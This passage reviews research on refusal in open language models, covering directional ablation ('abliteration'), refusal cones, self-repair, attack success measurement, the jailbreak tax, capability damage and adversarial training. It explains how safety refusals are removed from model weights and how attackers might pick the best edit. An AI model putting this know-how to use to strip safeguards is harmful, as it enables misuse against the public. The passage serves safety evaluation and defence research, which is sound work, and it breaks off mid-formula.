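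Defenders may benefit more from translation than attackers, because some of their tools take more effort to build. Sudakov and colleagues trained a probe, a simple classifier that takes activations as input, to detect when a model was giving a wrong answer to a trivia question. When they applied it to other models' converted activations, it scored between 0.66 and 0.69, on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. That is too unreliable for a safeguard by itself, but a company that runs many open models could use translation to reuse its monitoring tools.

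### Do models organise refusal alike?

If a map trained on ordinary instructions can also translate the refusal direction from one model to another, the two models may relate refusal to other concepts in similar ways. This would be a stronger finding than each model having a refusal direction, because those directions might not correspond to each other.

Cristofano's *Universal Refusal Circuits Across LLMs* (2026) makes the strongest version of this claim, reporting that edits to refusal carried over in eight pairs of models. It is a single-author preprint and leaves some details unexplained. It describes OpenAI's open GPT-OSS-20B as an anonymised internal model, and it reports using 300 prompts from JailbreakBench, although Sudakov and colleagues say that benchmark contains 100 misuse behaviours.

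The results from Sudakov and colleagues are better documented, but they do not establish that refusal is universal. The success rate was 7% for one pair of models and 85% for another, which suggests that the correspondence is partial, unless the gap arises because some models are easier to steer than others. The seven models they tested are also small and come from only three developers, whose training data probably overlap.

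The models may also share a representation of harm rather than of refusal. Arditi and colleagues noted that their own refusal directions might represent either one. A model can learn what is dangerous from ordinary text before any refusal training. Murphy and Brostow found that base models already represent the relations between everyday words similarly, so they may represent dangerous topics similarly too. A converted vector could then make the second model represent a request as harmless, even if the two developers had trained their models to refuse in different ways.

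Nguyen and colleagues got three refusal directions from one base model, which gives some reason to expect such differences. If the training method alone can change the direction, models from different developers probably differ more in how they refuse than in their knowledge of what is harmful.

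## Why does refusal often survive an edit made with full access?

Rerunning a method on each new model gives an edit in that model's own coordinates, so mismatched coordinates are no longer an obstacle. Even so, many edited models still refuse some harmful requests, and a few refuse almost as often as before. A model's residual refusal is the share of harmful test requests it still refuses after an edit.

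Some refusal survived even in the experiments that made directional ablation well known. Arditi and colleagues tested their edited models with and without the default system prompt, the instructions that a developer places before the user's request. On one benchmark, the edited Llama 2 7B gave harmful answers to 79.9% of requests without the system prompt but only 22.6% with it. For Llama 2 70B, the rates were 62.9% and 4.4%. For three Qwen models, the system prompt changed the rate by less than 10 percentage points. An edit can evidently remove refusal in one setting and leave most of it in another, although the system prompt doesn't protect against people who run the model themselves, because they can leave it out.

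Refusal may survive the edit because the model represents it in more than one way, because later layers undo the edit, or because the researchers estimated the wrong direction.

### One direction or several?

Wollschläger, Elstner and colleagues (2025) argue in *The Geometry of Refusal in Large Language Models* that many directions control refusal, not just the single one Arditi and colleagues proposed. They searched for directions by optimisation instead of subtracting one average activation from another. Adding more of a direction had to make refusal more likely, and removing it had to make the model answer harmful requests that it used to refuse, without changing its behaviour on harmless ones.

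They found whole cones of such directions. A cone contains every mixture

λ₁b₁ + λ₂b₂ + … + λₙbₙ

where the b's are directions at right angles to each other, no λ is negative and at least one is positive. Negative amounts are excluded because they would push against refusal.

Wollschläger and colleagues also found that removing one direction in an early layer can change the model's later activations along another, even when the two are at right angles, because the layers in between are nonlinear. They therefore looked for directions along which activations stay the same when the others are removed, and still found several that control refusal.

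*LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately* (2025) reports that a model's activations at the end of the user's request group according to whether the request is harmful. At the few formatting tokens that follow the request in a chat model's input, the activations group according to whether the model refuses. The two groupings do not always match closely. Steering along either the harmfulness direction or the refusal direction could cause refusals, but the two had opposite effects in a task designed to separate them. An edit that removes the refusal signal may therefore leave the model's recognition of harm intact, and later layers could still act on it.

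*There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* accepts that refusal has many directions but argues that steering along them all has much the same effect. It compares 11 directions from different kinds of refusal, such as refusing hate speech, declining a task the model can't do and asking for missing information. In Gemma 2 9B, the cosine similarity between two of these directions was typically 0.4 to 0.6. Adding almost any of them strongly enough made three models refuse nearly every request, including harmless ones. The choice of direction mainly affected the wording of the refusal.

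Removing the directions had much less uniform effects. The table shows the share of previously refused harmful requests that each model stopped refusing.

| Direction removed | Qwen 7B | Llama 3 8B | Gemma 2 9B |
|---|---|---|---|
| From one kind of refusal | 0.9% to 73.5% | 14.1% to 39.1% | 0% to 14.1% |
| From a mixture of all 11 kinds | 87.1% | 69.5% | 81.1% |

Even the mixed direction left 12.9% to 30.5% of these refusals in place. The results for single kinds of refusal are harder to interpret because the paper also reports that removing a direction based on safety refusals made such refusals collapse, yet in these tests that direction changed the outcome for only 2% to 14% of requests.

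### A refusal signal with two components

To see when these accounts conflict, suppose a model calculates two numbers, a and b, for every request and refuses if a + b is above a threshold. For some harmful request, a is 3 and b is 2, so the total is 5.

If the threshold is 4, the unedited model refuses, but removing either component stops the refusal, because removing a leaves a total of 2 and removing b leaves 3. If the threshold is 1.5, the model still refuses after either edit, because each component is enough to cause a refusal without the other.

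A cone of refusal directions therefore doesn't explain by itself why some refusal remains. Wollschläger and colleagues selected directions whose removal stops refusals, as in the model with the higher threshold, so having more of them gives an attacker more ways to succeed. Refusal survives only when the remaining components are strong enough to cause it.

This can vary by request. With a threshold of 4, the model would still refuse a more blatantly harmful request with a = 6 and b = 5 after either edit. Llama 2's system prompt may have a similar effect if it strengthens a component that the edit does not remove.

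Removing one direction can be enough even when refusal has two components. In the example, refusal depends only on the sum a + b, so removing the part of each request that lies along the diagonal (1, 1) brings the sum to 0. The request (3, 2), for instance, becomes (0.5, −0.5). An average over several kinds of refusal is likely to lie closer to such a diagonal than an average over one kind, which could explain why the mixed direction worked better.

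Removing a single direction would not be enough to prevent refusal if a later layer checked a and b separately. Suppose the model refuses when either a or b is above 1. For a request with a = 5 and b = 0, removing the part along the diagonal (1, 1) leaves (2.5, −2.5), and the model still refuses because 2.5 is above 1.

The example also suggests why adding a direction can cause refusals even when removing it doesn't stop them. If an estimated direction poorly matches the one refusal depends on, adding more of it can compensate. Ablation can't be scaled up this way. As with a direction borrowed from another model, it removes only a share c² of the signal, where c is the cosine between the two directions. If c is 0.5, the signal falls by 25%, which may still leave it above the threshold.

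The 11 directions estimated in Gemma typically have cosines of 0.4 to 0.6 with each other, which would correspond to a reduction of 16% to 36%. This is only a rough guide, because nobody knows how close any of the estimates is to a true direction.

### Refusal that returns after the edit

When an edit removes part of a model's computation, later layers may compensate, which researchers call self-repair. Young (2026), in *Is Abliteration Getting Harder?*, cites 2023 experiments by McGrath and colleagues and suggests that self-repair may explain the refusal that remains after an edit. "Abliteration" is the popular name for directional ablation written into a model's weights. Young did not measure self-repair, so its contribution to his results is unknown.

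*There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* cites more specific evidence from Prakash and colleagues, who found refusal features that stay dormant unless earlier ones are suppressed. In the two-number example, b would normally be 0 and rise to 2 only after an edit removed a. Researchers looking for refusal directions in the unedited model would miss b because it would be 0 for every request, so they would have to examine the model again after the first edit to find it.

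A simpler reason applies to models that rescale each block's output before adding it to the residual stream, such as Gemma 2, Gemma 4, OLMo 2 and Olmo 3.1. Editing the weights makes the output perpendicular to the refusal direction, but the rescaling multiplies each number in the output by a different factor, which can restore a component along that direction.

In the earlier example of ablation, the refusal direction was (0.6, 0.8), and the edit left (0.8, −0.6). If rescaling then halves the second number, the result is (0.8, −0.3), whose component along the refusal direction is 0.6 × 0.8 − 0.8 × 0.3 = 0.24 instead of 0. The proof by Arditi and colleagues that editing weights is equivalent to ablation therefore doesn't cover an edit made before this kind of rescaling.

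When Young corrected one kind of edit for this leak, the remaining refusal fell in all four models he tested, by 3.1 to 19.9 percentage points. The leak therefore accounts for some of the remaining refusal, but not all of it. In Gemma-4-31B, which had the largest reduction, the average score on five tests of ability also fell by 21.4 points.

### When the estimate is at fault

An estimated refusal direction depends on which harmful and harmless prompts the researchers compare. If the harmful prompts are about hacking and the harmless ones are about cooking, the difference between their average activations reflects both refusal and topic. Petrov (2026), in *On the Failure of Topic-Matched Contrast Baselines in Multi-Directional Refusal Abliteration*, tested whether harmless prompts on the same topics would give better directions.

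Directions from matched topics worked much worse than directions from unmatched topics. In Qwen3.5-2B, the matched directions never stopped more than one refusal in a set of ten test prompts, while the unmatched ones could stop all ten. Someone who had tried only the matched prompts might have concluded that the model was robust.

Petrov argues that matching the topics cancels most of the difference between the activations and leaves a vector too short to have an effect. But ablation, as Arditi and colleagues define it, first scales the direction to a length of 1, so a short difference should not be a problem by itself. A small difference is also harder to estimate precisely, which could make the direction inaccurate. This is not a complete explanation either, because one set of matched directions scored 60% on Petrov's measure of how well the directions captured refusal, not far below the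 69% for the unmatched ones.

Petrov's result comes from one small model and may not hold for others. *Not All Refusals Are Equal* (Hadetskyi, Pasquini and Sorokin, 2026) also compared harmful and harmless prompts on the same subject, cybersecurity, but its edits reduced refusal in many models. Petrov's experiment is still a useful warning that an edit may fail because of a poor estimate rather than because the model resists editing.

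### Why the same edit works better on some models

Hadetskyi and colleagues applied one kind of directional edit to 24 open models with between 0.6 billion and about a trillion parameters. Refusal fell by as much as 38.9 percentage points in Qwen3-8B but by only 1.4 points in Qwen3-14B, a larger model from the same family. It fell by 22.8 points in Kimi K2, the largest model in the study, and did not fall in Mistral-Large. Model size was therefore a poor predictor of how well the edit worked.

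They conclude that the method of safety training was the strongest predictor. Models trained with direct preference optimisation (DPO), which uses pairs of preferred and rejected answers, had a median reduction of about 30 points, compared with 5 to 8 points for models trained with GRPO, a form of reinforcement learning. But all six GRPO models were from the Qwen3 family, so the effect of the training method cannot be separated from the effect of whatever else those models share. One of the six, Qwen3-8B, was also among the most susceptible models.

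How much an edit reduces refusal also depends on how often the model refused beforehand. Qwen3-0.6B, for example, already answered many harmful requests, so there was less refusal to remove. Hadetskyi and colleagues detected refusals by matching phrases and changed no more than 30% of each model's layers. They acknowledge that other methods can remove refusals from models that seemed resistant in their tests, including Mistral-Large.

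Refusal can also survive because the people editing the model want to keep some of it. These researchers work for a security company and wanted models that would help with authorised hacking tests but still refuse other harmful requests. On their own test prompts, editing Kimi K2 reduced its refusal of cybersecurity requests from 100% to 7%, while it still refused 44% to 100% of requests in five other categories. The separation was weaker on public benchmarks, where refusal of cybercrime requests fell only from 88% to 51%.

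This fits with their comparison of refusal directions in five other models. The direction for cybersecurity had an average cosine similarity of 0.56 to 0.70 with the directions for other subjects, compared with 0.94 between those for violence and illegal goods. An edit based on one subject may therefore leave many refusals on another if the model's directions for the two subjects don't align closely.

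*A Granular Study of Safety Pretraining under Model Abliteration* (2025) provides better evidence that training affects how much refusal survives. It applied the same edit to versions of a small model that differed in the safety data used for pretraining (the initial training on large amounts of text). Versions trained with several kinds of safety data kept more of their refusals, and the most resistant version still refused most harmful requests. Differences between model families can't explain the result, because these versions shared an architecture. But the test used only 100 prompts per model, and a different edit might have removed more refusals.

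### Are newer models harder to edit?

If developers have improved their safety training, the same method should leave more refusal in newer models. The developer of one refusal-removing edit claims that older models usually lose their refusals easily to direction-based edits, while the latest models often do not. That developer's own edit is optimisation-based, meaning it adjusts the weights so that the model processes harmful requests more like harmless ones, without first estimating a refusal direction.

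Young tested this claim on five pairs of models, each with an older and a newer release from the same family. Each search for an edit was limited to 100 attempts, and every edit had the same limit on how much it could change the start of the model's answers to harmless requests. An automatic judge then counted refusals of 972 harmful requests set aside for testing. The table shows the newer model's refusal rate minus the older one's, in percentage points.

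| Older and newer model | Before editing | After direction-based edits (average) | After the optimisation-based edit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-32B and Qwen3.8-27B | +13.1 | +10.7 | +34.4 |
| Gemma-2-27B and Gemma-4-31B | +1.0 | +4.7 | −26.0 |
| OLMo-2-32B and Olmo-3.1-32B | +0.8 | +36.9 | −2.5 |
| Mistral Small 2409 and 3.2 | +17.9 | −1.2 | −0.7 |
| Qwen2.5-7B and Qwen3.5-4B | +16.4 | +17.3 | +14.2 |

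After direction-based edits, the newer models kept anywhere from 1 point less refusal than the older ones to 37 points more. After the optimisation-based edit, they kept from 26 points less to 34 points more. The newer models showed no general trend towards greater resistance, and the two kinds of edit often gave different results for the same pair of models.

Some of these differences could be due to chance. Young repeated the search for the smallest pair with a different random seed, and residual refusal changed in all ten combinations of model and edit, by a median of 9.4 points and a maximum of 25.2. The new seed also eliminated the 14.2-point difference found after the optimisation-based edit.

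Young ran only one search for each edit on the larger models, so he had to assume that their results vary as much as those of the small pair. He estimated this variation in two ways, once as constant and once as dependent on the refusal rate. Only the increase for OLMo after direction-based edits exceeded both estimates. Even this result is somewhat uncertain, because the increase does not exceed the upper end of the second estimate.

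The OLMo increase is unlikely to reflect stricter refusal before the edit, since the two unedited models refused almost equally often. Stricter refusal before the edit could explain the result for the larger Qwen pair, where the newer model refused 13.1 points more before the edit and the gap was 10.7 points after direction-based edits. In the Mistral pair, the newer model also refused more before the edits, but the gap almost vanished afterwards. Young suggests that training on more varied refusals may have caused the OLMo increase, citing an experiment in which such training made this kind of edit less effective on a small OLMo model.

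The results also depended on the test requests. Of the 972 requests, 200 came from a collection of malicious coding requests that Young had helped compile, and the rest came from public test sets. Direction-based edits left 49.3 points more refusal in the newer Gemma model than in the older one on the coding requests, but 6.8 points less on the public sets. Gemma's small average increase therefore came entirely from the coding requests. OLMo's increase appeared in both groups, at 4.8 points on the coding requests and 45.2 on the public sets.

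Even a clear difference within a pair would not prove that newer safety training was responsible, because the models also differ in size, architecture and training data. Young also collected only one answer to each request and switched off the models' reasoning, so the results may differ for models that reason before answering.

### Residual refusal under a fixed budget

Young's results show how much refusal remains after a particular search for an edit, and a determined attacker might leave far less. One direction-based edit did not reduce refusal in Gemma-4-31B, which refused 89.3% of the harmful requests before the edit and 90.1% afterwards. The optimisation-based edit reduced the rate to 0.6%. Testing only the first edit would have made the model look highly resistant.

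A search on one of the larger models took a median of 18 minutes for a direction-based edit and 81 minutes for the optimisation-based one. An attacker could run many more searches, accept greater changes to the model or combine several methods. A stronger attack would therefore leave at most as much refusal as Young's study found.

Young also tested eight edited models that other people had published. Four of them refused less often than his best edited version of the same model. For Qwen3.8-27B, the published version refused 1.4% of the harmful requests, compared with 14.0% for Young's. The predictions of such versions differed more from the original model's, but their average scores on tests of ability stayed within one point of the original's. One of them was a version of Olmo-3.1-32B, the newer model in the pair with the clearest sign of increased resistance, and it refused only 0.7%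 of the requests.

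## Does a compliant answer mean that the attack worked?

A model that no longer refuses can still give a wrong or useless answer. Many attack success rates count such answers as successes because they count every answer that is not a refusal. An attack helps someone do harm only if the model attempts the task and its answer is correct and useful.

Suppose an edited model complies with 95 out of 100 harmful requests, but only 60% of those answers are correct. It gives 57 useful answers (95 × 0.60). Another edit might make the model comply with only 75 requests but damage its abilities less, so that 80% of the answers are correct. The model would then give 60 useful answers, even though the attack success rate is 20 points lower.

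*SORRY-Bench* (Xie, Qi and colleagues, 2024), a test with 440 unsafe requests, classifies answers by their content and ignores their tone. Substantial help counts as compliance even if the model first apologises or warns that the request is unethical, and an answer that opens with "Sure" but offers nothing helpful counts as a refusal. The help does not have to be correct to count as compliance.

### How reliably can researchers count refusals?

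The method that needs the least computation searches each answer for phrases such as "I cannot" or "sorry". It misses refusals that are worded differently, and it counts answers that include a warning as refusals. The main alternative is to have another language model judge each answer, which is slower and can also be wrong.

Xie and colleagues collected more than 7,000 human judgements to test such methods. According to Young's 2026 study of edited models, which cites their work, keyword matching agreed with the human labels at κ = 0.37. WildGuard, a model trained to detect refusals and harmful content, reached 0.61, and language models fine-tuned as judges reached about 0.81.

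Cohen's kappa, or κ, measures how far two sets of labels agree beyond what chance would produce:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Suppose a person and a keyword search each label half of 100 answers as refusals. If they chose at random, they would agree on about 50 answers. If they agree on 80, κ is (0.80 − 0.50) / (1 − 0.50) = 0.6. A value of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means no more agreement than chance.

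κ also depends on how common refusals are. If the person and the search each label only 5 of the 100 answers as refusals, chance alone produces agreement on about 90.5. Agreement on 94 answers then gives a κ of only about 0.37. A low κ for a model that hardly ever refuses can therefore go along with few actual disagreements.

When Young compared keyword matching with WildGuard in his four larger pairs, κ was 0.73 for the unedited models and 0.40 for the edited ones. By his counts, the two methods disagreed on 8% of the unedited models' answers and 28% of the edited models' answers. Agreement did not fall because refusals became too rare for κ to be informative, since WildGuard still labelled about 32% of the edited models' answers as refusals, compared with about 80% for the unedited models.

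Reports differ on whether keyword matching finds too many refusals or too few. Young cites an unreviewed comparison by a practitioner, in which keywords found 3 to 5 refusals per 100 prompts and a language-model judge found more than 33. If those figures are right, keyword matching would make an edit look far more successful than it was. Young expected the same pattern in his own data but did not find it. When he searched for keywords in only the first 100 tokens of each answer, the average refusal rate across 42 edited models was within half a percentage point of the average WildGuard gave. But for individual models, the two rates differed by an average of 7 percentage points, and either one could be higher.

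The length of the text searched also affects keyword matching. When Young searched up to 512 tokens, keyword matching gave a refusal rate 8.4 points higher than WildGuard's on average. Long answers often contained a warning or disclaimer near the end, which keyword matching counted as a refusal and WildGuard did not.

An earlier paper, *Comparative Analysis of LLM Abliteration Methods* (Young, 2025), gives a stronger example of this error. It checked 900 answers from six edited models with both a keyword list and a classifier trained to separate refusals from disclaimers. The keyword list counted 72.2% as non-refusals, while the classifier counted 95.7%. For Qwen2.5-7B, the figures were 50% and 100%.

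Removing general words such as "illegal" and "unethical" from the list raised its figure to 96.8%, close to the classifier's. But the shorter list found only 28% of the answers the classifier labelled as refusals, and most of the answers it flagged were not refusals according to the classifier. Two methods can report almost the same rate while disagreeing about which answers are refusals, so the close average match in Young's later study doesn't show that keyword matching works.

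Young notes that no one has validated WildGuard against human labels on the answers of edited models, so we don't know which method was right about these models. In the later study, WildGuard agreed well with a second judge model (κ = 0.82), but two judges can make the same mistakes. Differences of a few points between edited models are therefore hard to interpret, especially in studies that rely on phrase matching alone, such as the comparison of 24 models by Hadetskyi and colleagues.

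A search that tries many edits and keeps the one with the fewest refusal phrases may favour an edit that mainly changes the model's wording, or one that happened to do well on the search prompts. In Young's later study, the method with the fewest refusal phrases on the search prompts also left the least refusal on new prompts in only 7 of 12 comparisons.

### Answers that are neither refusals nor harmful

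Treating every non-refusal as harmful would overstate the harm, even if refusals were counted perfectly. In Young's four larger pairs, WildGuard labelled 32.3% of the edited models' answers as refusals, and a separate classifier judged 75.1% of the rest to be harmful. So about 51 of every 100 requests produced a non-refusal that was judged harmful.

The other non-refusals were rarely gibberish. In the main runs, an automatic check flagged at most 0.6% of any model's answers as empty, repetitive or unreadable. This makes the results more informative than success rates that may include nonsense, such as those Xu and colleagues report for vectors copied between models.

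About two-thirds of the non-refusals in the main runs were cut off at the 512-token limit. The judges had only the opening of these answers, so their verdicts don't show whether the model would have gone on to give the details someone would need. A classifier can also detect that a text is about making a weapon, but this doesn't show whether the instructions would work.

### How edits affect a model's abilities

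Checking whether harmful instructions work takes expert knowledge and can be dangerous, so researchers mostly test edited models on harmless tasks with known answers. Lower scores on those tasks suggest that the model's harmful answers have also become less reliable, though not necessarily by the same amount.

Young's 2025 comparison tested three models after edits by three tools. On grade-school mathematics problems, the largest gain (1.5 percentage points) and the largest loss (18.8 points) both came from Yi-1.5-9B. It solved 70.9% of the problems before editing, 72.4% after an edit by one tool and 52.1% after an edit by another. The loss is too large to be chance, although the gain is small enough that it could be.

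Young suggests that the parts of a model that handle mathematics may overlap with those that handle refusal. Mathematics may also be sensitive because one wrong step can spoil a whole solution. Even if there is overlap, the damage was avoidable, because the other two tools left Yi's mathematics score almost unchanged.

Other abilities can suffer more. Most of the 21.4-point average loss that Young found in Gemma-4-31B after correcting an edit for rescaling came from coding. The model's score fell by 53 points on one coding test and 34 on another, and by about 10 each on the tests of knowledge and of following instructions. These four falls account for nearly all of the average loss. The score on the fifth test, grade-school mathematics, can therefore barely have changed, so testing only mathematics would have missed the damage.

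### Why the first token is a poor guide to damage

Tools that edit models often estimate damage from KL divergence instead of running such tests. They give the original and edited models harmless prompts and compare the probabilities that each assigns to the first token of its answer:

KL = Σ P(i) log (P(i) / Q(i))

Here P(i) is the probability that the original model assigns to token i, Q(i) is the probability that the edited model assigns to it, and the sum runs over the whole vocabulary. In Young's 2025 comparison, one tool produced KL divergences between 0.043 and 1.646 across eight models. He measured both KL divergence and mathematics scores for three of them, and the results are below.

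| Model edited by the same tool | First-token KL divergence | Change in mathematics score (points) |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-7B | 0.043 | −4.47 |
| Yi-1.5-9B | 0.248 | −18.81 |
| Mistral-7B | 0.317 | −0.15 |

Of the three models, the one with the largest divergence lost almost nothing, while the one with the smallest divergence lost more than 4 points. So a low divergence does not guarantee a small loss, but three models are too few to establish how the two measures are related.

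A first-token measure cannot detect damage that appears later in an answer. Suppose that solving a problem takes 100 tokens after the first, that any wrong token ruins the solution, and that the original model gets each one right with probability 0.999. It solves the problem about 90% of the time, because 0.999¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.90. If an edit leaves the first token's probabilities unchanged but lowers the chance of getting each later token right to 0.995, the model succeeds only about 61% of the time, even though the first-token KL divergence is 0. Real models can sometimes correct their mistakes, so their accuracy may not fall this quickly as answers get longer.

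A large divergence can also be harmless. Suppose the original model opens its answers with "Sure" 90% of the time and "Certainly" 10% of the time, and an edit reverses these proportions. The KL divergence is then about 1.76, higher than any value in Young's comparison, although the rest of the answer might be the same.

The measure can also miss damage to a skill that few of its harmless prompts require, because it averages over all of them. For example, we can tell little from a model's first token on a recipe request about whether it can still write working code.

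Young's 2026 study found no correlation between first-token divergence and the change in average ability across 56 edited models (ρ = −0.03, where −1 or 1 would be a perfect relationship). The edits had all met a limit of 0.1 on first-token divergence during the search, and this narrow range makes any relationship harder to detect. But the two largest losses of ability occurred within that limit, so meeting it was not enough to prevent serious damage.

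Young also measured divergence over whole answers. He took the original models' answers to 350 harmless prompts and calculated how much less likely each edited model was to produce the same tokens. Models that diverged more tended to lose more ability, with a correlation of −0.48. This measure predicts lost ability better than first-token divergence does, but the correlation is too weak for it to replace direct tests.

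### The jailbreak tax

Testing an edited model on ordinary mathematics shows whether the edit damaged it in general, but not how well it answers questions it would have refused without the attack. In *The Jailbreak Tax*, Nikolić, Sun and colleagues (2025) measured this using harmless questions with known answers. They made models refuse the questions, used jailbreaks to get past the refusals, and checked whether the answers were right.

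Some tests used a system prompt or fine-tuning to make a model refuse biology or mathematics questions. Others reworded mathematics problems to be about subjects such as bombs, so that the model's own safety training made it refuse. The strange wording might have made these problems harder to solve, so the tests also measured the model's accuracy on versions about subjects such as magical creatures, which it would answer.

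They define the jailbreak tax as the share of the original accuracy that is lost:

tax = (original accuracy − accuracy after the jailbreak) / original accuracy

The accuracy after the jailbreak covers only the questions the model answered. In the example at the start of this section, suppose the model would get 80% of the answers right if it had never learned to refuse. The edit with 95% compliance and 60% accuracy then has a tax of (80 − 60) / 80 = 25%, and the edit with 75% compliance has no tax. Readers need the success rate as well as the tax, because an attack that produces one correct answer and 99 refusals also has no tax. The tax can also look too low if an attack works mainly on easy questions.

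Nikolić and colleagues tested eight kinds of attack, mostly on Llama 3.1 models from 2024. The attack that reduced accuracy most, by up to 92%, used another language model to rewrite the request repeatedly until the target complied. Llama 3.1 70B, for example, normally solved 93.9% of the grade-school mathematics problems, but under this attack it solved only about 8% of those it answered, a relative drop of 91%.

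Attacks that were equally good at preventing refusals could reduce accuracy by very different amounts, and larger models did not lose less accuracy. On Claude 3.5 Haiku, two rewriting attacks got an answer to more than 99% of the reworded problems, but accuracy fell by up to 26%. The wrong answers could look convincing. In one case, a jailbroken model set out a detailed calculation and arrived at 7 kilograms instead of 20. A judge that only checked for refusal would have counted this as a success.

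Nikolić and colleagues did not test edits to embeddings or activations, so their 92% figure does not apply to these attacks. An attack that rewrites a question can remove information or distract the model from the task, whereas directional ablation does not change the wording. Fine-tuning was the only one of the eight attacks that changed the model's weights, and it largely preserved accuracy. An edit to activations may therefore also preserve most of the model's accuracy, unless it damages the calculations that the task needs.

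### More compliance without much more skill

David and Gervais (2026), in *Ablating Safety*, come closer to measuring this for edits to activations. They tested small open models on legitimate security work, such as repairing vulnerable code and sorting reports of software flaws, and scored refusals, attempts and correctness separately. They also included requests outside the permitted work to see whether an edit meant to help with security tasks would make the models comply with misuse.

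Removing a single refusal direction raised the models' average security score only from 0.46 to 0.50, on a scale from 0 to 1. It raised unsafe compliance, the share of out-of-scope requests the models complied with, from 0.10 to 0.47. Fine-tuning the models on security tasks instead raised the score to 0.87 and unsafe compliance only to 0.13. This suggests that the models had scored poorly mainly because they lacked skill or practice, which they could not gain from having refusals removed. The fine-tuning examples covered the same kinds of task as the test, so part of the gain may come from learning what kind of answer the test expected.

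The test had only ten out-of-scope requests, so on the three models that took it in full, a rise in unsafe compliance from 0.10 to 0.47 would mean going from 3 unsafe answers out of 30 to 14. The requests were also deliberately general, so a model could comply without producing anything that would work in an attack. Removing four directions at once gave a security score of 0.51 without increasing unsafe compliance, which suggests that the size of the increase depends heavily on the edit.

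The models had at most 3 billion parameters. Removing refusals would improve performance much more in a more capable model that refuses a task it could do well. Young cites supporting evidence from a 2026 study by Carleo and colleagues, in which edited coding models agreed to insert security flaws into programs, but how often they succeeded depended on their size. Epoch AI's report on GLM-5.3 shows that the largest open models now have considerable skill in this area, so a lack of ability limits them much less.

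### Can developers count on the damage?

The evidence suggests that removing refusals usually does little damage to a model, so developers of open models can't rely on such damage as protection. Across the 42 edited models in the main runs of Young's 2026 study, the change in average ability ranged from a loss of 4.2 points to a gain of 0.9. In Young's 2025 comparison, two of the three tools lowered mathematics scores by less than 0.3 points on average. Both studies used general tests, and losses this small would make little difference to someone seeking harmful help.

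Some edits made models more useful for ordinary purposes. In the 2026 study, 41 of the 42 edited models refused significantly fewer harmless requests than their originals did. Many people therefore have a legitimate reason to prefer these models, and their use could reveal which edits work well.

General tests can miss side effects. Young cites a 2026 study by Fafuła in which edited models made more optimistic decisions on a task that had never caused refusals. Such a change could mislead a user without lowering any benchmark score, but it would not reliably stop the model from helping with something harmful.

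Attackers can also avoid the damaged models by testing several edits on ordinary mathematics or coding problems and keeping the one that does best, or by downloading a version that someone else has already tested. Results varied widely in Young's comparisons, so an attacker who gets a bad result with one edit may still get a good one with another.

Wrong answers are also less of an obstacle when the attacker can check them. In the example with 57% useful answers, three independent attempts at a request would produce at least one useful answer about 92% of the time (1 − 0.43³ ≈ 0.92). The true figure would be lower because a model often repeats its mistakes, so real attempts are not independent. A person writing an exploit can run the code and discard the failures. Errors would hinder someone following instructions for a dangerous chemical process much more, because that person may have no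 safe way to find out which answer is right.

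## Does robustness to one kind of attack carry over to another?

Edits rarely ruin a model, so developers who want to protect an open model have to train it to resist them. This training usually targets one kind of attack, and an attacker can choose another. Outsiders can't edit a hosted model's activations, but its developers still have a reason to test edits themselves, because a successful edit might be a sign of text attacks that nobody has found yet.

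### Can internal attacks predict text attacks?

Che and colleagues tested how far such warnings can be trusted, partly through the attempts to recover unlearned biology knowledge described earlier. They trained Llama 3 8B with each of eight unlearning methods, saved eight versions per method, and added one published model, for 65 models in all. They ran five text attacks and six internal attacks on every model. One internal attack changed embeddings, one changed activations, and four changed weights, by fine-tuning on biology papers (in two ways), fine-tuning on unrelated text, or deleting the least important weights. The text attacks represented attacks that an evaluator has not foreseen, because none of the unlearning methods had trained against them.

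An evaluator could use an internal attack to rank models by their vulnerability to text attacks, or to set an upper limit on what text attacks can achieve. An attack that restored all the lost knowledge in every model would always give a valid upper limit, but it would not help rank the models.

Models that revealed more knowledge under attacks on embeddings or activations also tended to reveal more under the best text attack. The same was true of deleting weights and fine-tuning on unrelated text. Text attacks predicted each other's results better, with correlations between 0.78 and 0.97. When Che and colleagues used the results of four attacks to predict the worst result from text, their predictions had a correlation of 0.77 with the actual results using text attacks alone, and 0.83 when they could include internal attacks. Including internal attacks did not improve predictions of the average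 result of text attacks.

Three combinations of the 11 attack results accounted for 89% of the variation between models, which suggests that many of the attacks exploit related weaknesses. However, most of the 65 models are snapshots from only eight training runs, so this is weaker evidence than 65 independent models would provide.

Fine-tuning on biology papers provided the upper limit on recovered knowledge. The better of two fine-tuning versions recovered at least as much as the best of five text attacks on 64 of the 65 models. The UK AI Security Institute also supplied a text attack that only some members of the team could see. Fine-tuning matched or beat that attack on 60 of the 65 models.

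This limit is often far above what text attacks achieve. In the earlier results, the strongest internal attacks recovered most of the lost biology knowledge for seven of the eight unlearning methods, while text attacks recovered much less. A developer who relied on the limit would prepare for much greater leaks through text than any of the five text attacks caused. That may be sensible for dangerous knowledge, but the limit is little help in deciding which of two hosted models is safer to release.

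The limit is also only an observed pattern, and it did not always hold. Che and colleagues repeated the experiment on nine versions of Llama 3 8B, eight trained to refuse harmful requests and one trained to comply with them. On the eight refusing models, fine-tuning again did at least as well as the best of the five text attacks, but it generally did no better than a commercial attack that spreads a request over several messages. They found no clear correlation between the success of internal attacks and that of the five text attacks, although nine models are too few to rule one out.

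A model's weakness on one set of questions also poorly predicted its weakness on a different test of biology knowledge, once the researchers controlled for its ordinary score. Every model in both experiments came from Llama 3 8B, so the pattern may differ in other model families.

### What an embedding attack can rule out

Embedding attacks can be used to test a model against text attacks because every text of a given length corresponds to a sequence of embeddings. If a complete search over embedding sequences of that length found none that made the model answer, then no text of that length could make it answer.

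In practice, an embedding attack doesn't search every possible embedding, and Che and colleagues also limited how large a change their attack could make. A failed embedding attack is therefore evidence, but not proof, that a model resists text attacks. As explained earlier, a successful one doesn't show that any text would work.

The embedding attack needed about 1,200 passes through the model, compared with roughly 2,600 to 26,000 for the two text attacks that use the model's gradients. Another text search needed only 630, so embedding attacks don't always need fewer passes. They are most useful for comparing many versions of a model during training, before running slower text searches on a few of them.

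### Training a model to refuse while under attack

Adversarial training exposes a model to attacks during training and teaches it to refuse anyway. Finding an effective text at every training step would take a great deal of computation, so several methods change embeddings or activations instead. Yu, Hambardzumyan and colleagues (2024), in *Robust LLM safeguarding via refusal feature adversarial training*, write the goal in roughly this form:

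maximise over the weights: average of [ minimum over |δ| ≤ ε of S(h + δ) ]

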